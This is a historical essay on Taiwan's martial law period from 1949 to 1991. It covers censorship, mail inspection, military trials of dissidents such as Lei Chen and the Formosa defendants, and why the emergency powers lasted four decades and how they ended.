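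The government also restricted the use of languages other than Mandarin. In 1974 it banned *The Scholar Swordsman*, a daily half-hour puppet show in Taiwanese that had started in March 1970. The show was so popular that children skipped school and farmers left their fields to watch it. Schools punished pupils for speaking anything but Mandarin. The writer Apyang Imiq, who belongs to the indigenous Truku people, recalled asking why his parents had never taught him their language. His mother answered that her school had made her wear a sign around her neck for speaking it.

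### Letters and telephones

Martial law added to a power to inspect mail that the government already had. In December 1948 the Republic of China enacted a statute on spot checks of mail and telecommunications during the rebellion. Under the text published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, a local commander needed intelligence that Communist agents or other lawbreakers were active in the area. The commander had to apply jointly with the highest local civilian authority, and the request went through a regional headquarters to the cabinet for approval. The statute limited what inspectors could look for, and people they wronged could report them for punishment.

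Taiwan did not get these safeguards. The statute's first article exempted areas under martial law. Inspectors there worked under Article 11 of the Martial Law Act, which let the commander open mail "when necessary". So when Chen declared martial law five months later, he also removed the need for outside approval. The Garrison Command inspected mail and monitored telecommunications, but there does not seem to be a reliable figure for how many letters it opened or telephones it tapped.

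### Lei Chen and Free China

The magazine Free China at first supported the government. Its publisher was the philosopher Hu Shih, and its editors, including Lei Chen, backed the fight against communism. As Chiang Kai-shek's powers grew, the magazine turned to Taiwan's own politics. In 1956 it wrote that censorship could not work unless the government locked people inside a small world.

Jen Yu-te (2009) found in *中國國民黨宣傳決策核心與媒體的互動(1951-1961)* that from the mid-1950s the KMT's propaganda leaders preferred to win magazines over with personal contacts and money, and used party discipline against contributors who were KMT members. In the late 1950s they turned to state power against publications that would not cooperate.

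In 1960, the year the National Assembly lifted the presidential term limit, Lei and others began organizing a China Democratic Party, and the Garrison Command acted at once. Lei received a ten-year sentence for failing to report a Communist agent and for spreading Communist propaganda, according to Changhua County's school slides on the period, and the government closed the magazine. He remained in prison until 1970, according to *Hunger strike in prison continues* (1985) by the International Committee for Human Rights in Taiwan.

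Neither charge mentioned the new party, but the timing makes it the most likely reason for the arrest, because Free China had already been criticizing the government for years. The charges also helped the prosecution by making the trial about Communist agents, which fitted the emergency's official purpose, rather than about martial law's ban on parties.

The next opposition magazine to sell as well as Free China was the Taiwan Political Review in 1975. It lasted five issues. The authorities condemned the last one for "severe incitement of civil unrest", according to the Asia Pacific Forum history. In 1976 they arrested the magazine's deputy editor, Huang Hua, over four articles in which he argued for non-violent reform.

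### Formosa

Opposition candidates formed a coalition for the elections that Chiang Ching-kuo suspended in December 1978. In the summer of 1979, some of them started Formosa magazine under the veteran politician Huang Hsin-chieh. The magazine published four issues and opened service offices across Taiwan, and the Asia Pacific Forum history calls it a "political party without a name".

On 10 December 1979, Human Rights Day, the magazine held a rally in Kaohsiung that drew about 10,000 people and ended in clashes with the police, which each side blamed on the other. Van der Wees wrote that police surrounded a peaceful crowd and used tear gas. According to a report from the time, reprinted in the Taipei Times (1999), the commander of the Garrison Command blamed "a few unlawful elements" for inciting violence, and the police said the organizers had not obtained the advance approval that martial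 law required. The organizers may well have lacked approval, but that is not evidence of the plot against the state that military prosecutors later alleged.

Three days later the authorities began arresting the movement's leaders, and the Garrison Command detained 152 people in all. After protests from US senators and Taiwanese groups abroad, Chiang Ching-kuo agreed to hold the trials in public and try fewer people in military courts. On 20 February 1980 the Garrison Command released 91 people, charged eight with insurrection before a military court and sent 37 to the civilian courts. These figures leave 16 people unaccounted for, some of whom may have been among the ten a military court tried that May for hiding Shih Ming-teh, one of the eight charged with insurrection.

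The trial of the eight opened on 18 March and lasted nine days. Newspapers reported the defendants' arguments about democracy and independence at length, although they normally had to avoid these subjects. The court convicted all eight. It sentenced Chang Chun-hung to 12 years, and the lawyer Yao Chia-wen stayed in prison until January 1987.

The case failed as a way of controlling information. In December 1980, voters elected relatives of the prisoners to the national bodies, and several of these new members started their own magazines. By the summer of 1982 there were about a dozen opposition magazines. According to the Asia Pacific Forum history, later bans cost publishers money but also increased sales.

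### How many people military courts tried

The best figures come from the Transitional Justice Commission, a government body that investigated Taiwan's authoritarian period. In February 2020 it published a database of political trials with records of about 10,000 people, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2020). A year later the commission released a breakdown of the political cases from 1949 to 1991, which the Taipei Times (2021) reported:

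| Outcome or characteristic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Death sentences | 1,153 |
| Life sentences | 169 |
| Prison terms of 10 to 15 years | 1,628 |
| Prison terms of 5 to 10 years | 1,498 |
| Cases decided in the 1950s | nearly 51% |
| Defendants born in Taiwan | 55% |
| Youngest and oldest defendant | 11 and 84 years |

These figures are best read as a minimum for political repression because the database leaves out people whom the authorities killed without a trial (Chung, 2020). By October 2021 the commission had identified 21,257 victims of state violence (Taipei Times, 2021), though this figure probably covers a broader group than defendants. The database is also of little use for estimating how many civilians faced military judges overall, because it covers political cases, while the Martial Law Act also let military courts try robbery and homicide.

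The commission linked Chiang Kai-shek to 3,195 cases, more than any other official. As president he had the final say on sentences but did not sit as a judge, although news reports say that he "presided" over the cases. The commission found that his interventions were critical in making sentences heavier, and that military judges learned to impose harsh sentences to please him. Sentences became milder as defendants gained access to lawyers and more independent judges in the mid to late 1950s.

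Money may also have motivated informers and officials, who could profit when a wealthy suspect was convicted. A statute of June 1950 allowed informers to receive 30 percent of the property that a court confiscated from a Communist agent, and the officials who handled the case to receive 35 percent for bonuses and expenses. The government ended this arrangement in December 1953 and paid rewards from the budget instead.

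### Controls that did not need martial law

The government could have censored a great deal without martial law. Dluhošová's *Censorship and Publication Control in Early Post-War Taiwan* covers 1945 to 1949, when officials in Taiwan already controlled publishing under the Republic's ordinary publishing law. The KMT government had passed its Publication Act in 1930 (Wang Liang-ching, 2011, *蔣介石和 1958 年出版法修正案的審議風潮*). Hu Shih, who later published *Free China*, called the act a way of guarding against the people.

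The Publication Act was not tied to a declared emergency. Under the June 1958 version published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, the interior ministry and local governments enforced it. To a publisher, its penalties would have seemed much like the Garrison Command's. According to the Grand Justices in J.Y. Interpretation No. 294 (1992), officials could issue a warning or a fine, prohibit sale or import, seize copies, suspend a periodical or cancel its registration.

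| Control | Main legal basis | Did it depend on martial law? |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison Command bans and seizures | Martial Law Act, Article 11, and its regulations | Yes |
| Opening mail without cabinet approval | Martial Law Act, Article 11 | Yes |
| Military trials of civilians | Martial Law Act, Article 8, and the Statute for Punishment of Rebellion, Article 10 | Yes |
| Death penalty for sedition | Statute for Punishment of Rebellion | No |
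| Bans, seizures and suspensions by civilian officials | Publication Act | No |
| Cap on newspapers | Ordinance of 1952 | Apparently not, since it outlasted martial law by five months |
| Supervision of radio and television | Broadcasting and Television Act, from 1976 | No |

Sedition law depended only partly on martial law. The April 1950 version of the Statute for Punishment of Rebellion, published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, made death the only penalty for its most serious offences, whether or not martial law was in force. But it sent civilians to a military court only if they had committed the offence in an area under martial law. An expiry date on Chen's martial law decree would therefore have changed who judged dissidents, and probably how fairly, but not the crime or the sentence. It would also have removed soldiers from bookshops but left the civilian censors in place. When martial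 law ended in 1987, control of publications passed to the Government Information Office.

### From military secrets to the president's family

Under the mail statute of December 1948, inspectors had to look first for leaks of military secrets, then for financial crime, and then for rumours that could cause unrest or harm the state. By the early 1980s, censors were acting against articles about prison conditions, Taiwan's diplomatic isolation, plans for an opposition party, and the KMT and the Chiang family. Few of these articles seem likely to have helped an invading army.

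Practice changed more than the rules did. The early censorship regulations already prohibited defaming leaders, and the Publication Act of 1930 had required respect for the KMT's doctrine. But the danger that had made such broad rules look reasonable faded. In 1949 Communist troops were advancing on the coast opposite Taiwan, and the government had cause to fear agents among the refugees. In October 1984 officials from the Garrison Command, the Government Information Office and the KMT met to discuss "thought pollution". According to the minutes, which three dissident magazines obtained and printed, a senior officer demanded severe punishment for people whose opinions slandered the head of state.

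## Why did the powers continue for four decades?

By the late 1960s, the KMT had practically given up on the emergency's official purpose, which was to suppress a rebellion and recover the mainland. But the People's Republic of China, which the Communists founded on the mainland in 1949, never stopped threatening Taiwan. The common explanation that the KMT kept its wartime powers after the threat had gone is therefore only half right.

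### The threat from 1949 to 1991

| Date | Event | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | The government loses the mainland and moves to Taiwan | Taiwan's survival is in doubt |
| 1954–55 | First Taiwan Strait crisis, over islands near the Chinese coast | The danger rises, and the United States signs a treaty to defend Taiwan |
| 1958 | Second crisis, with heavy shelling of the island of Kinmen | The danger rises again, and Chiang Kai-shek plays down the use of force to recover the mainland |
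| 1965 | Chiang's last serious attempt to invade the mainland comes to nothing | Recovering the mainland becomes mostly a slogan |
| 1971 | The Republic of China loses its UN seat to the People's Republic | The claim to govern all China loses international support |
| 1979 | The United States ends recognition, and the People's Republic stops its regular shelling of Kinmen | Taiwan is more isolated, but the last regular fighting ends |
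| 1991 | Lee Teng-hui gives up unification by force | Beijing continues to threaten Taiwan |

Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence Under Authoritarianism*, judged that the threat to Taiwan was no longer existential once American support was clear, although observers disagree about how severe the threat was. The 1958 shelling of the islands of Kinmen and Matsu may have been partly a political signal. According to a Chinese official's recollection published by the Wilson Center, Mao Zedong chose the islands because Taiwan was too far away to bomb, and he expected the shelling to shock the international community.

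Taiwan still faced a threat from Beijing in the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the threat definite but limited. It estimated that Beijing would lose at least 400 to 500 planes defeating Taiwan's air force and could land a million soldiers only with horrendous losses. It thought Beijing was aiming mainly at Taiwan's political will.

The prospect of retaking the mainland faded much sooner. According to Time magazine, Chiang spoke of reconquest "next year" for the first five or six years after the retreat, and later of "soon" or "when the time is ripe". In a confidential report to Washington, the American Embassy in Taipei (1958) described how the doctrine changed. Until September 1958 the KMT had taught that an armed assault would come first, starting from Kinmen and Matsu, and would set off uprisings on the mainland within three months. Chiang reversed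 this doctrine at a press conference on 29 September. Within a week the party's newspaper explained that the real base for the counterattack was the people of the mainland, and that Taiwan's army would therefore support a revolt after it had begun.

This made the emergency very hard to end. Under the Temporary Provisions, it would last until the rebellion was over, and the KMT now expected to end the rebellion through an uprising that it could not start itself. Otherwise, the emergency could end only if the president stopped calling the government in Beijing a rebellion, as Lee eventually did.

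A danger of attack would have been a different justification, with no obvious end. The People's Republic still threatens Taiwan, so if the threat alone justified martial law, Taiwan would still need it.

The government's use of its powers also fits the official purpose poorly. Greitens argues that from the early 1950s Chiang worried more about an uprising in Taiwan than about an invasion, which he thought unlikely. The security agencies at first mostly pursued people from the mainland whom they accused of working for the Communists, and later mostly native Taiwanese whom they accused of seeking independence. The KMT had a reason to oppose independence, since it would have ended the claim to the mainland, but supporters of independence weren't part of a Communist rebellion.

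### The government's defence

When the government lifted martial law in July 1987, its spokesman said it had applied the emergency measures only "to a very limited degree", Taiwan Review reported. He said the government had no other choice in 1949 and had since achieved prosperity, stability and progress towards democracy.

Arrest figures give the first claim some support. By the premier's count, the secret police made 23,000 political arrests in the first months of 1950. The provincial police commissioner reported 1,345 arrests in the first ten months of 1964. Greitens found that about three-quarters of the documented political cases had occurred by 1960, in the first third of the martial law period.

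The state kept people under surveillance even as arrests fell. *Coercive institutions and repression in Taiwan*, by Greitens (2016), attributes the drop in violence partly to reforms of the security agencies in the early 1950s. Better intelligence let the agencies watch people and act early, so they had less need for mass arrests and executions. By 1967 the National Security Bureau, which coordinated the other agencies, held nearly 140,000 files and other records on suspected spies, independence activists and others. A former deputy head of the Investigation Bureau, the justice ministry's security agency, recalled that in 1979 each of its 2,000 investigators had 30 to 40 informants. Using the higher figure, Greitens calculated that this agency alone had one informant for every 132 adults. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the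 book Greitens based on this research, Brooks concluded that, in general, states can be repressive without open violence.

Estimates of the number of victims still differ widely. The Taipei Times cited a 2007 justice ministry report that counted 29,470 political cases in military courts and 140,000 victims. Greitens gives almost the same totals, but for cases the authorities investigated, and estimates that about 10,000 people stood trial. Greitens's reading seems better because it agrees with the military courts' own records. On either reading, "very limited" describes the 1970s better than the 1950s.

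The argument that emergency rule helped the economy grow is harder to judge. The government publication Taiwan Today put economic growth at roughly 9.7 percent a year since the early 1950s. A study of terrorism, as summarized by the US Office of Justice Programs, argued that martial law had controlled unrest that could have disrupted Taiwan's transition to a modern economy. Order probably helped investment. But Taiwan also carried out land reform in these years, and Taiwan Today credited the growth to incentives to produce. None of this shows that the economy needed military trials or a ban on new parties, least of all in the 1980s, when Taiwan was already prosperous.

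Some politicians still defend the decision to impose martial law in 1949. In December 2024 the KMT legislator Sra Kacaw said it was meant to "protect Taiwan" from a possible Communist attack, according to the Taipei Times. This is a reasonable defense of the decision, but critics object mainly to how long martial law lasted. According to a history in the Asia Pacific Forum's library, martial law is normally short and a parliament must review it. In Taiwan, suppressing the rebellion became a political excuse for 38 years of martial law, while the National Assembly never faced a full re-election.

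The government's own statements in 1987 weaken the claim that the Communist threat required martial law. Its spokesman said that the threat "has not diminished", and Premier Yu Kuo-hwa explained that lifting martial law meant only that Taiwan could now handle a crisis democratically. Taiwan may well have been less able to do so in 1950. But if the threat was as great in 1987 as before, it cannot alone explain why martial law had lasted until then.

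### The president decided when the emergency was over

Wang Shih-chieh, one of the National Assembly members who proposed the Temporary Provisions, wrote that they would expire once the government had suppressed the rebellion, according to the Taipei Times. In 1966, Chiang similarly promised that the National Assembly would take back his emergency powers once the rebellion was over.

As Hu pointed out, the president decided whether the rebellion was over. Neither promise gave anyone else a say. After 1960 the president had a personal reason not to end the emergency, because ending it would have restored the two-term limit.

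Taiwan Review defended the larger powers of 1966 by quoting Abraham Lincoln, who supposed that as commander-in-chief he could take any measure that would best subdue the enemy. Lincoln said this during a four-year war, and he had to win an election during it. By 1966, Chiang had not fought on the mainland for 17 years, and the delegates who re-elected him had been in office since the 1940s.

The emergency lasted partly because Chiang could keep his powers by doing nothing. An expiry date addresses this reason most directly, because he would have needed other people to agree at regular intervals that the emergency should continue.

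### The emergency kept its supporters in office

The delegates of the National Assembly would have decided whether to renew the powers. In 1966, 1,022 of the 1,437 delegates present seconded the motion to enlarge the president's powers. The emergency also protected their seats, because it prevented new elections. It is hard to believe that they would have let the same powers lapse.

The KMT had a similar interest. The American Embassy in Taipei reported that the party justified its dominance by saying that China was in a revolutionary situation and that the KMT alone had charge of the revolution. The slogan about counterattacking the mainland was a necessary part of this doctrine. The opposition replied that one-party "tutelage", meant to prepare China for constitutional government, had ended when the constitution took effect. It argued that the KMT should have become an ordinary party and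 was using the slogan to prolong tutelage. The embassy thought too radical a change to the doctrine might threaten Taiwan's political stability, and that this partly explained why the government resisted such a change.

Native Taiwanese had the most to gain from new elections but had little say. They made up about 85 percent of the population, but Greitens found that they made up only 1.3 percent of the army's generals in the 1960s and 15.8 percent in the 1980s. According to the Asia Pacific Forum history, the magazine Free China complained in July 1958 that no central government agency had a single Taiwanese in it. This may have been an exaggeration, but the summary of the US State Department's 1982 human rights report in the Alaska Legislature's files describes much the same problem. It says the KMT "retains control" through martial law.

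With an expiry date, the powers might have lapsed in the 1950s for lack of a quorum to renew them. From 1960, delegates would probably have kept renewing them unless voters had first been able to choose new delegates.

### The security agencies needed a danger

Greitens argues that a dictator has to choose between two kinds of security force. Several rival agencies, drawn from a narrow group, protect against a coup because they watch one another, but they know little about ordinary people and tend to use indiscriminate violence. A single coordinated system with informants throughout society is better at preventing an uprising. On the mainland, Chiang had relied on two intelligence bureaus that were bitter rivals. In Taiwan he feared the population more, so he had his son Chiang Ching-kuo merge and coordinate the agencies. The National Security Bureau, which dates from 1955, was part of this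 reform.

The emergency gave these agencies much of their work and authority. When martial law ended, the government transferred control of entry and exit to the civilian police, and the military could no longer try civilians. There is also some evidence that the agencies defended their powers. In the early 1950s the provincial governor, K.C. Wu, proposed that only civilian officers make arrests for non-military crimes, but Chiang Ching-kuo blocked it.

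The security agencies could also make the danger look greater than it was. Former members of the Investigation Bureau said that agencies competing for rewards and promotion exaggerated the number and abilities of enemy spies and invented cases. One such case involved 130 people. In November 1953 the KMT's own intelligence division complained that high rewards were leading to entrapment and forged evidence. The agencies also treated some of one another's staff as suspects. At least 60 senior people in the Investigation Bureau were caught up in a series of connected spy cases.

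Some reports supported Chiang's belief that Communist agents had come to Taiwan among the refugees, but outsiders could not easily tell how many. Chiang Ching-kuo claimed to have broken up 550 Communist conspiracies between 1950 and 1954. When the British government suggested in 1950 that there might be some truth to the talk of Communist infiltration, American diplomats in Taipei saw "no merit" in the idea.

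It is less clear how far the security agencies prolonged the emergency. In the reviews by Feaver and colleagues, Wright criticized Greitens for concentrating on the dictator's choices when security forces also anticipate and resist attempts to control them. In Taiwan, the leader's choices are hard to separate from the agencies' actions because Chiang Ching-kuo ran the agencies for years before he became president.

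An expiry date would have made the agencies justify their powers regularly. But the delegates who voted on renewal would have depended on the same agencies for information about the threat.

### Ending it meant giving up the claim to China

The word "rebellion" implied that the Republic of China was still the lawful government of the whole country. If the government had declared the rebellion over without winning, it would have accepted the Communists as rulers of the mainland. It would also have undermined the argument for keeping members of parliament who represented mainland provinces.

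Some supporters of unification were still making this case in the late 1980s. A 1988 article in the Journal of Sunyatsenism, quoted in the Taipei Times, argued that the Provisions had "contributed invaluably" to the stability of the base for retaking China and gave the government flexibility while the country was divided. When Lee ended the emergency in 1991, he made the concession they feared, saying that Taiwan would now regard the Chinese Communist Party as a political entity that controlled the mainland.

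This helps explain why the Temporary Provisions lasted until 1991, but it does not explain martial law well. The government lifted martial law in 1987 while insisting that the country was still in the period of mobilization against the rebellion. It could have done the same in 1970 without giving up any claim.

An expiry date could have separated the emergency powers from the question of who governed China, though it could not have settled that question. The government could have let some of the powers lapse on a set date and still described the Communists as rebels.

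### Censorship protected the emergency itself

To argue that the emergency should end, people needed information about the danger and freedom to discuss it, and martial law restricted both. In January 1959, Free China published a reader's letter titled "Why the Military Should Consider Themselves Dogs", and the authorities investigated the magazine for revealing military secrets.

The government watched this argument closely, as the case of Lei Chen, the editor of Free China, shows. In late 1958 the American Embassy in Taipei thought that Chiang's softer line on the counterattack had given the opposition "potent" new arguments, and it expected the opposition to make greater efforts before the 1960 presidential election. In November 1958 the Garrison Command named Free China as a major target in its annual report, although the investigation of the magazine may have started before Chiang changed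 his line.

Greitens used the diary of the Garrison Command's head, Huang Chieh, to reconstruct what followed. In January 1959 Chiang grew angry when Lei's name came up at a meeting of security officials. He accused Lei of illegal links with the Communists and ordered several agencies to find a way to stop the magazine from publishing material that violated national policy. Two agents watched its office from outside. In 1960 the magazine criticized Chiang's consecutive terms as president, and Lei became involved in plans for a new party. Officials from the Garrison Command and at least seven other intelligence agencies then met regularly about the case from May to September. The Garrison Command arrested Lei on 4 September. According to the 8964 Museum, the arrest followed an editorial arguing that no one could stop a party from forming.

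The president could thus decide whether anyone was allowed to dispute his powers. Successful censorship also removed some of the evidence that people objected to them.

Many people censored themselves. People said during martial law that "everyone has a police headquarters in their hearts." Under rules from June 1950, each person had to have at least two associates, who could go to prison for one to seven years if that person turned out to be a spy.

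An expiry date would have put the emergency on the National Assembly's agenda, which the magazine Free China could not do. But newspapers would have covered the debate under the same censorship, so the public could have heard a real argument against renewal only if the censorship powers had lapsed first.

### Foreign pressure was weak until late

The United States had more influence over Taiwan than any other country did, and its diplomats knew about the arrests early on. In 1950 Consul General Robert Strong warned that Taiwan was entering "a reign of terror, more silken than in other countries". His successor, Karl Rankin, did not share Strong's view that repression was weakening the government and so harming American interests.

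In the early 1960s American officials reviewed whether the internal security systems of US allies worked. They recommended against giving Taiwan any help because its agencies had already neutralized any movement towards armed opposition, through what one section of the review called "saturation to the point of inefficiency".

Congress showed more interest after the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The House Subcommittee on Asian and Pacific Affairs' *Martial law on Taiwan and United States foreign policy interests* (1982) records a hearing on the subject. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 now governed unofficial relations between the two sides. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Honoring the Taiwan Relations Act Strengthens East Asian Stability* that earlier hearings on the act had focused "almost exclusively" on Taiwan's politics and human rights. Taiwan probably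 had to take this congressional criticism more seriously than before, because it had lost its treaty with the United States and needed support in Congress. Even so, martial law lasted more than eight years after the break.

A renewal date would have given foreign critics a regular occasion to object. In the 1950s and 1960s this would probably have made little difference, because the US government wanted Taiwan to be a stable anti-communist ally and complained little about the methods it used to remain one.

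## What ended the emergency, and what outlived it?

Chiang Ching-kuo chose to end martial law in 1987, though no deadline required him to. Taiwan did not repeal the Temporary Provisions until almost four years later, under a new president. Some controls that people associated with martial law lasted even longer because they rested on other laws.

### From a new party to the end of martial law

In 1986 a committee of leaders appointed by Chiang spent months discussing martial law. By the end of July the international press was reporting that the government might set a timetable for lifting it. *Changing Taiwan's anachronistic political system* (1986), an issue of the International Committee for Human Rights in Taiwan's bulletin, Taiwan Communiqué, cautioned that a timetable "could stretch far into the future".

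On 28 September opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), although martial law barred new parties. Within days the justice minister repeated that the ban was still in force, but the government did not arrest the founders. On 3 October an unnamed KMT official said the party's leaders had agreed to end martial law around the turn of the year, and possibly well before then, according to Taiwan Communiqué (1986). Legalizing new parties would take longer, the official added, because the Legislative Yuan would have to change several laws. On 7 October Chiang told Katharine Graham, who chaired the Washington Post, that his government would soon propose lifting martial law. The KMT's Central Standing Committee approved this unanimously on 15 October, as Taiwan Today reported.

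Another nine months passed before Chiang signed the order on 14 July 1987, and in that time the Legislative Yuan passed a new National Security Act. Martial law ended at midnight. The government also offered to shorten the sentences of civilians still in prison after military trials. Some of them had to wait, including Pai Ya-tsan, who had been in prison since 1975 for a leaflet of 29 hostile questions to Chiang, then premier, about his finances and policies. He was serving a life sentence and did not get out until April 1988, according to the Taipei Times (2019).

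### From the newspapers to the constitution

The ban on new newspapers ended on 1 January 1988. Chiang died twelve days later, and Lee Teng-hui became president.

In 1989 Lee's government began to describe China as "one country, two governments", and in May its finance minister attended a bank meeting in Beijing. This policy was hard to reconcile with the Temporary Provisions, which treated Beijing as a rebellion. Taiwan Communiqué's *Death of a Journalist* (1989) reported that on 17 April the justice minister had told the Legislative Yuan that the Provisions would have to go if the period of rebellion ended. It predicted a hard fight from the military, the secret police and the legislators elected on the mainland.

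In March 1990 thousands of students gathered at the Chiang Kai-shek Memorial Hall in Taipei, in what became known as the Wild Lily movement. Democracy activists had made repeal of the Provisions one of their main demands. Lee met the student leaders on the sixth day, and in June he convened a national affairs conference, which agreed to end the Provisions and return to full constitutional rule. According to the Taipei Times, two more large protests took place in Taipei in the Provisions' last month. The National Assembly then voted for repeal, and the period of rebellion ended on 1 May 1991.

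On the day the emergency ended for most of the population, temporary martial law began on Kinmen and Matsu, islands the military had been running as war zones. It lasted until November 1992.

### Pressure from below, from Washington or a choice at the top

Writers on Taiwan have attributed the end of martial law to domestic opposition, American pressure, economic growth and Chiang's own choice. *Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s*, on civilresistance.info, mentions the last three and describes the reforms partly as an adjustment to a more prosperous capitalist economy. Prosperity may have made reform more likely, but Taiwan's economy had been growing fast for three decades, so growth cannot explain why martial law ended in 1987 rather than earlier.

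The opposition's role is easier to date. On 19 May 1986 the publisher Cheng Nan-jung organized the first of the "Green Ribbon" demonstrations against martial law, and the DPP was founded in September. The KMT was already considering a timetable before then, and the press was writing about a possible one in July, so the DPP's founding did not start the process. It may well have sped it up, since five days later a KMT official was talking about the end of the year.

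American pressure had also grown. In early 1985 Taiwan's government admitted that its military intelligence had been involved in the murder in the United States of Henry Liu, who had written a critical biography of Chiang. A history in the Asia Pacific Forum's library lists what Washington did next:

- In 1985 Congress passed a resolution supporting democracy in Taiwan, and in August President Reagan signed an act with a section urging Taiwan's government to democratize.
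- In 1986 the House of Representatives asked Taiwan to lift the ban on new parties.
- In August 1986 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, visited Taiwan and publicly suggested ending both the ban and martial law.

Two senators also helped found a committee for democracy in Taiwan, according to Taiwan Communiqué (1986). Although these were requests rather than sanctions, the Asia Pacific Forum history credits this climate with protecting the DPP's founders from the fate of Lei Chen, an editor whom a military court imprisoned in 1960 while he was organizing a party. That seems plausible, and Chiang's decision to tell an American publisher about his plans suggests that he cared what Americans thought.

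At the time, the most common explanation was that Chiang, who was in his seventies, wanted to leave a good name. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reform in Taiwan* questioned this and suggested that the KMT's hardliners might be changing their minds. China Change's *Chiang Chang-kuo and the Democratization of Taiwan* (2013) gave Chiang less credit, arguing that rulers weigh the harm they would suffer from a crackdown against the harm from tolerating their opponents, and that by 1986 tolerance had become less harmful to them.

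This last account seems the most useful because it includes the influence of both the opposition and Washington. Protesters made martial law harder to enforce, and American attention made arrests more damaging to the government. The account also fits the contrast with December 1979, when the authorities responded to the Kaohsiung rally by arresting the opposition's leaders. Its weakness is that almost any reform can look afterwards like the option that would hurt the government least.

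On all these accounts, the end of martial law depended on the president's judgment. Chiang died six months after lifting it. If he had died a year earlier, his party's resolution would have been in place, but no law would have required his successor to carry it out.

### The date that members of parliament could not ignore

When the National Assembly voted to repeal the Temporary Provisions in April 1991, delegates elected in the 1940s already knew they would lose their seats by the end of the year. The emergency could no longer keep them in office, which probably made it easier for them to vote to end it.

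The Grand Justices set the deadline. In April 1990, while reviewing the budget, the Legislative Yuan had asked them whether the members elected on the mainland could stay in office. They answered on 21 June with J.Y. Interpretation No. 261. According to the Judicial Yuan's text, regular elections are indispensable to constitutional democracy, and none of the rules that had kept the old members in their seats let them stay indefinitely. The Grand Justices reasoned that their own 1954 ruling had been a response to the situation at the time, and that Article 28 of the constitution, which kept National Assembly delegates in office until the next Assembly met, was meant only to prevent a gap between assemblies. The 1972 amendment to the Temporary Provisions concerned the added members and did not prevent new elections for the rest.

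The ruling then set out what had to happen:

1. Members who could not do their work, or often failed to do it, had to leave immediately.
2. All others who had never faced re-election had to stop exercising their powers by 31 December 1991.
3. The government had to hold elections for new members, including some who would represent the country at large.

The old members left, and voters chose a new National Assembly in December 1991. The review date of 25 December 1950 had brought no such change, mainly because the emergency powers continued by default if the Assembly did not meet and vote. Inaction had kept the old members in office for four decades, but after 31 December 1991 they had no authority to sit unless someone took a new legal step to restore it.

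The old members also could not extend the deadline by an ordinary vote. The National Assembly could still amend the constitution, so in theory its delegates could have tried to lengthen their own terms. But they would have needed the votes of three-quarters of those present, and they would have had to act in public, a year after students had filled a square to demand their removal.

In 1954 the Grand Justices had let members stay in office because the alternative was an empty parliament. The third part of the 1990 ruling removed that excuse by ordering elections and allowing 18 months to prepare them. The at-large seats were a way to represent more than Taiwan's own districts without a vote on the mainland.

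The wording was only one cause, though. In 1990 the president was already meeting protesters and planning reforms, and the opposition was legal. In 1954 the Grand Justices had taken no more than eight days to give the cabinet the answer it needed. They would probably not have set such a date against Chiang Kai-shek's wishes, and he might not have obeyed it. A fixed date with a clear consequence makes disobedience obvious, but a court or parliament still has to insist on it.

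### A replacement law and a closed door

The National Security Act took effect as martial law ended. Its full title tied it to the "Period of National Mobilization for Suppression of the Communist Rebellion", which had not yet ended. The Los Angeles Times quoted the opposition politician Kang Ning-hsiang as saying he was watching the government's next move "cautiously".

In a statement printed by Taiwan Review, the government's spokesman rejected the charge that the Act was a "repackaging" of martial law. He said that civilians would no longer face military courts and that the new law covered a short list of subjects, such as entry and exit, security inspections and the defence of coasts and mountains. The end of military trials for civilians was a real change. But under Article 2, assemblies and associations still could not "advocate communism, or advocate splitting the country". The critics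 were therefore right about political speech, since a new party could now exist but could not lawfully campaign for an independent Taiwan.

The National Security Act also blocked appeals that the Martial Law Act had allowed. Article 10 of the Martial Law Act let civilians appeal a military court's judgment to an ordinary court from the day after martial law ended. Article 9 of the National Security Act moved unfinished cases to civilian prosecutors and courts but barred appeals against convictions that were already final.

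The Grand Justices upheld this bar on 18 January 1991 in J.Y. Interpretation No. 272. They accepted that the constitutionality of military trials of civilians depended on the right to appeal, but reasoned that martial law had lasted more than 30 years, evidence had become hard to collect, and reopening so many cases would threaten the stability of judgments and social order. Convicted people could still ask for a retrial or an "extraordinary appeal", a procedure for correcting legal errors in a final judgment. The Grand Justices added that their ruling applied only to this exceptional case and not to any other period of martial law.

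Old evidence was a real difficulty, since about half of the known political cases dated from the 1950s, but it was a much weaker reason to refuse an appeal to someone convicted in 1985. Perversely, the government had let martial law run for decades, and under the ruling its length became the reason to deny people their appeal. If martial law had ended after two or three years, most of the witnesses and files would still have been available. This is an argument for expiry dates regardless of how dangerous the emergency was.

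The bar on ordinary appeals has long outlasted the emergency. In 2016 the New Power Party, a small opposition party, proposed giving people convicted by martial law courts a right to request a retrial, the Taipei Times reported. The Act as amended in June 2022 still bars ordinary appeals, now in Article 17, according to Taiwan's national law database.

### Cheng Nan-jung

Cheng Nan-jung founded the magazine Freedom Era Weekly in 1984 to campaign for complete freedom of expression. Before July 1987 the secret police banned or confiscated about 95 percent of its issues, according to Taiwan Communiqué, which openly supported Cheng. He had registered 17 titles in case any were suspended.

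In December 1988, almost a year and a half after martial law ended, the magazine printed a draft constitution for an independent Taiwan. Hsu Shi-kai, a professor living in Japan who led a pro-independence organization, had written it. The Investigation Bureau called Cheng in for questioning on 5 January 1989. He refused to go, and he also ignored two court summonses on a sedition charge, arguing that the Statute for Punishment of Rebellion was unconstitutional.

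Cheng stayed in his office for 71 days, according to the Taipei Times. A High Court prosecutor issued a warrant on 4 April, and on the morning of 7 April at least 100 police officers surrounded the building and forced their way in. Cheng, who was 41, set himself on fire and died. Police said he had thrown petrol bombs at them, but the staff who were in the office denied it.

In this account, a civilian agency investigated Cheng, a civilian prosecutor issued the warrant and the police carried it out, with no involvement from the Garrison Command. The sedition statute was still in force because only its rule on military trials had depended on martial law.

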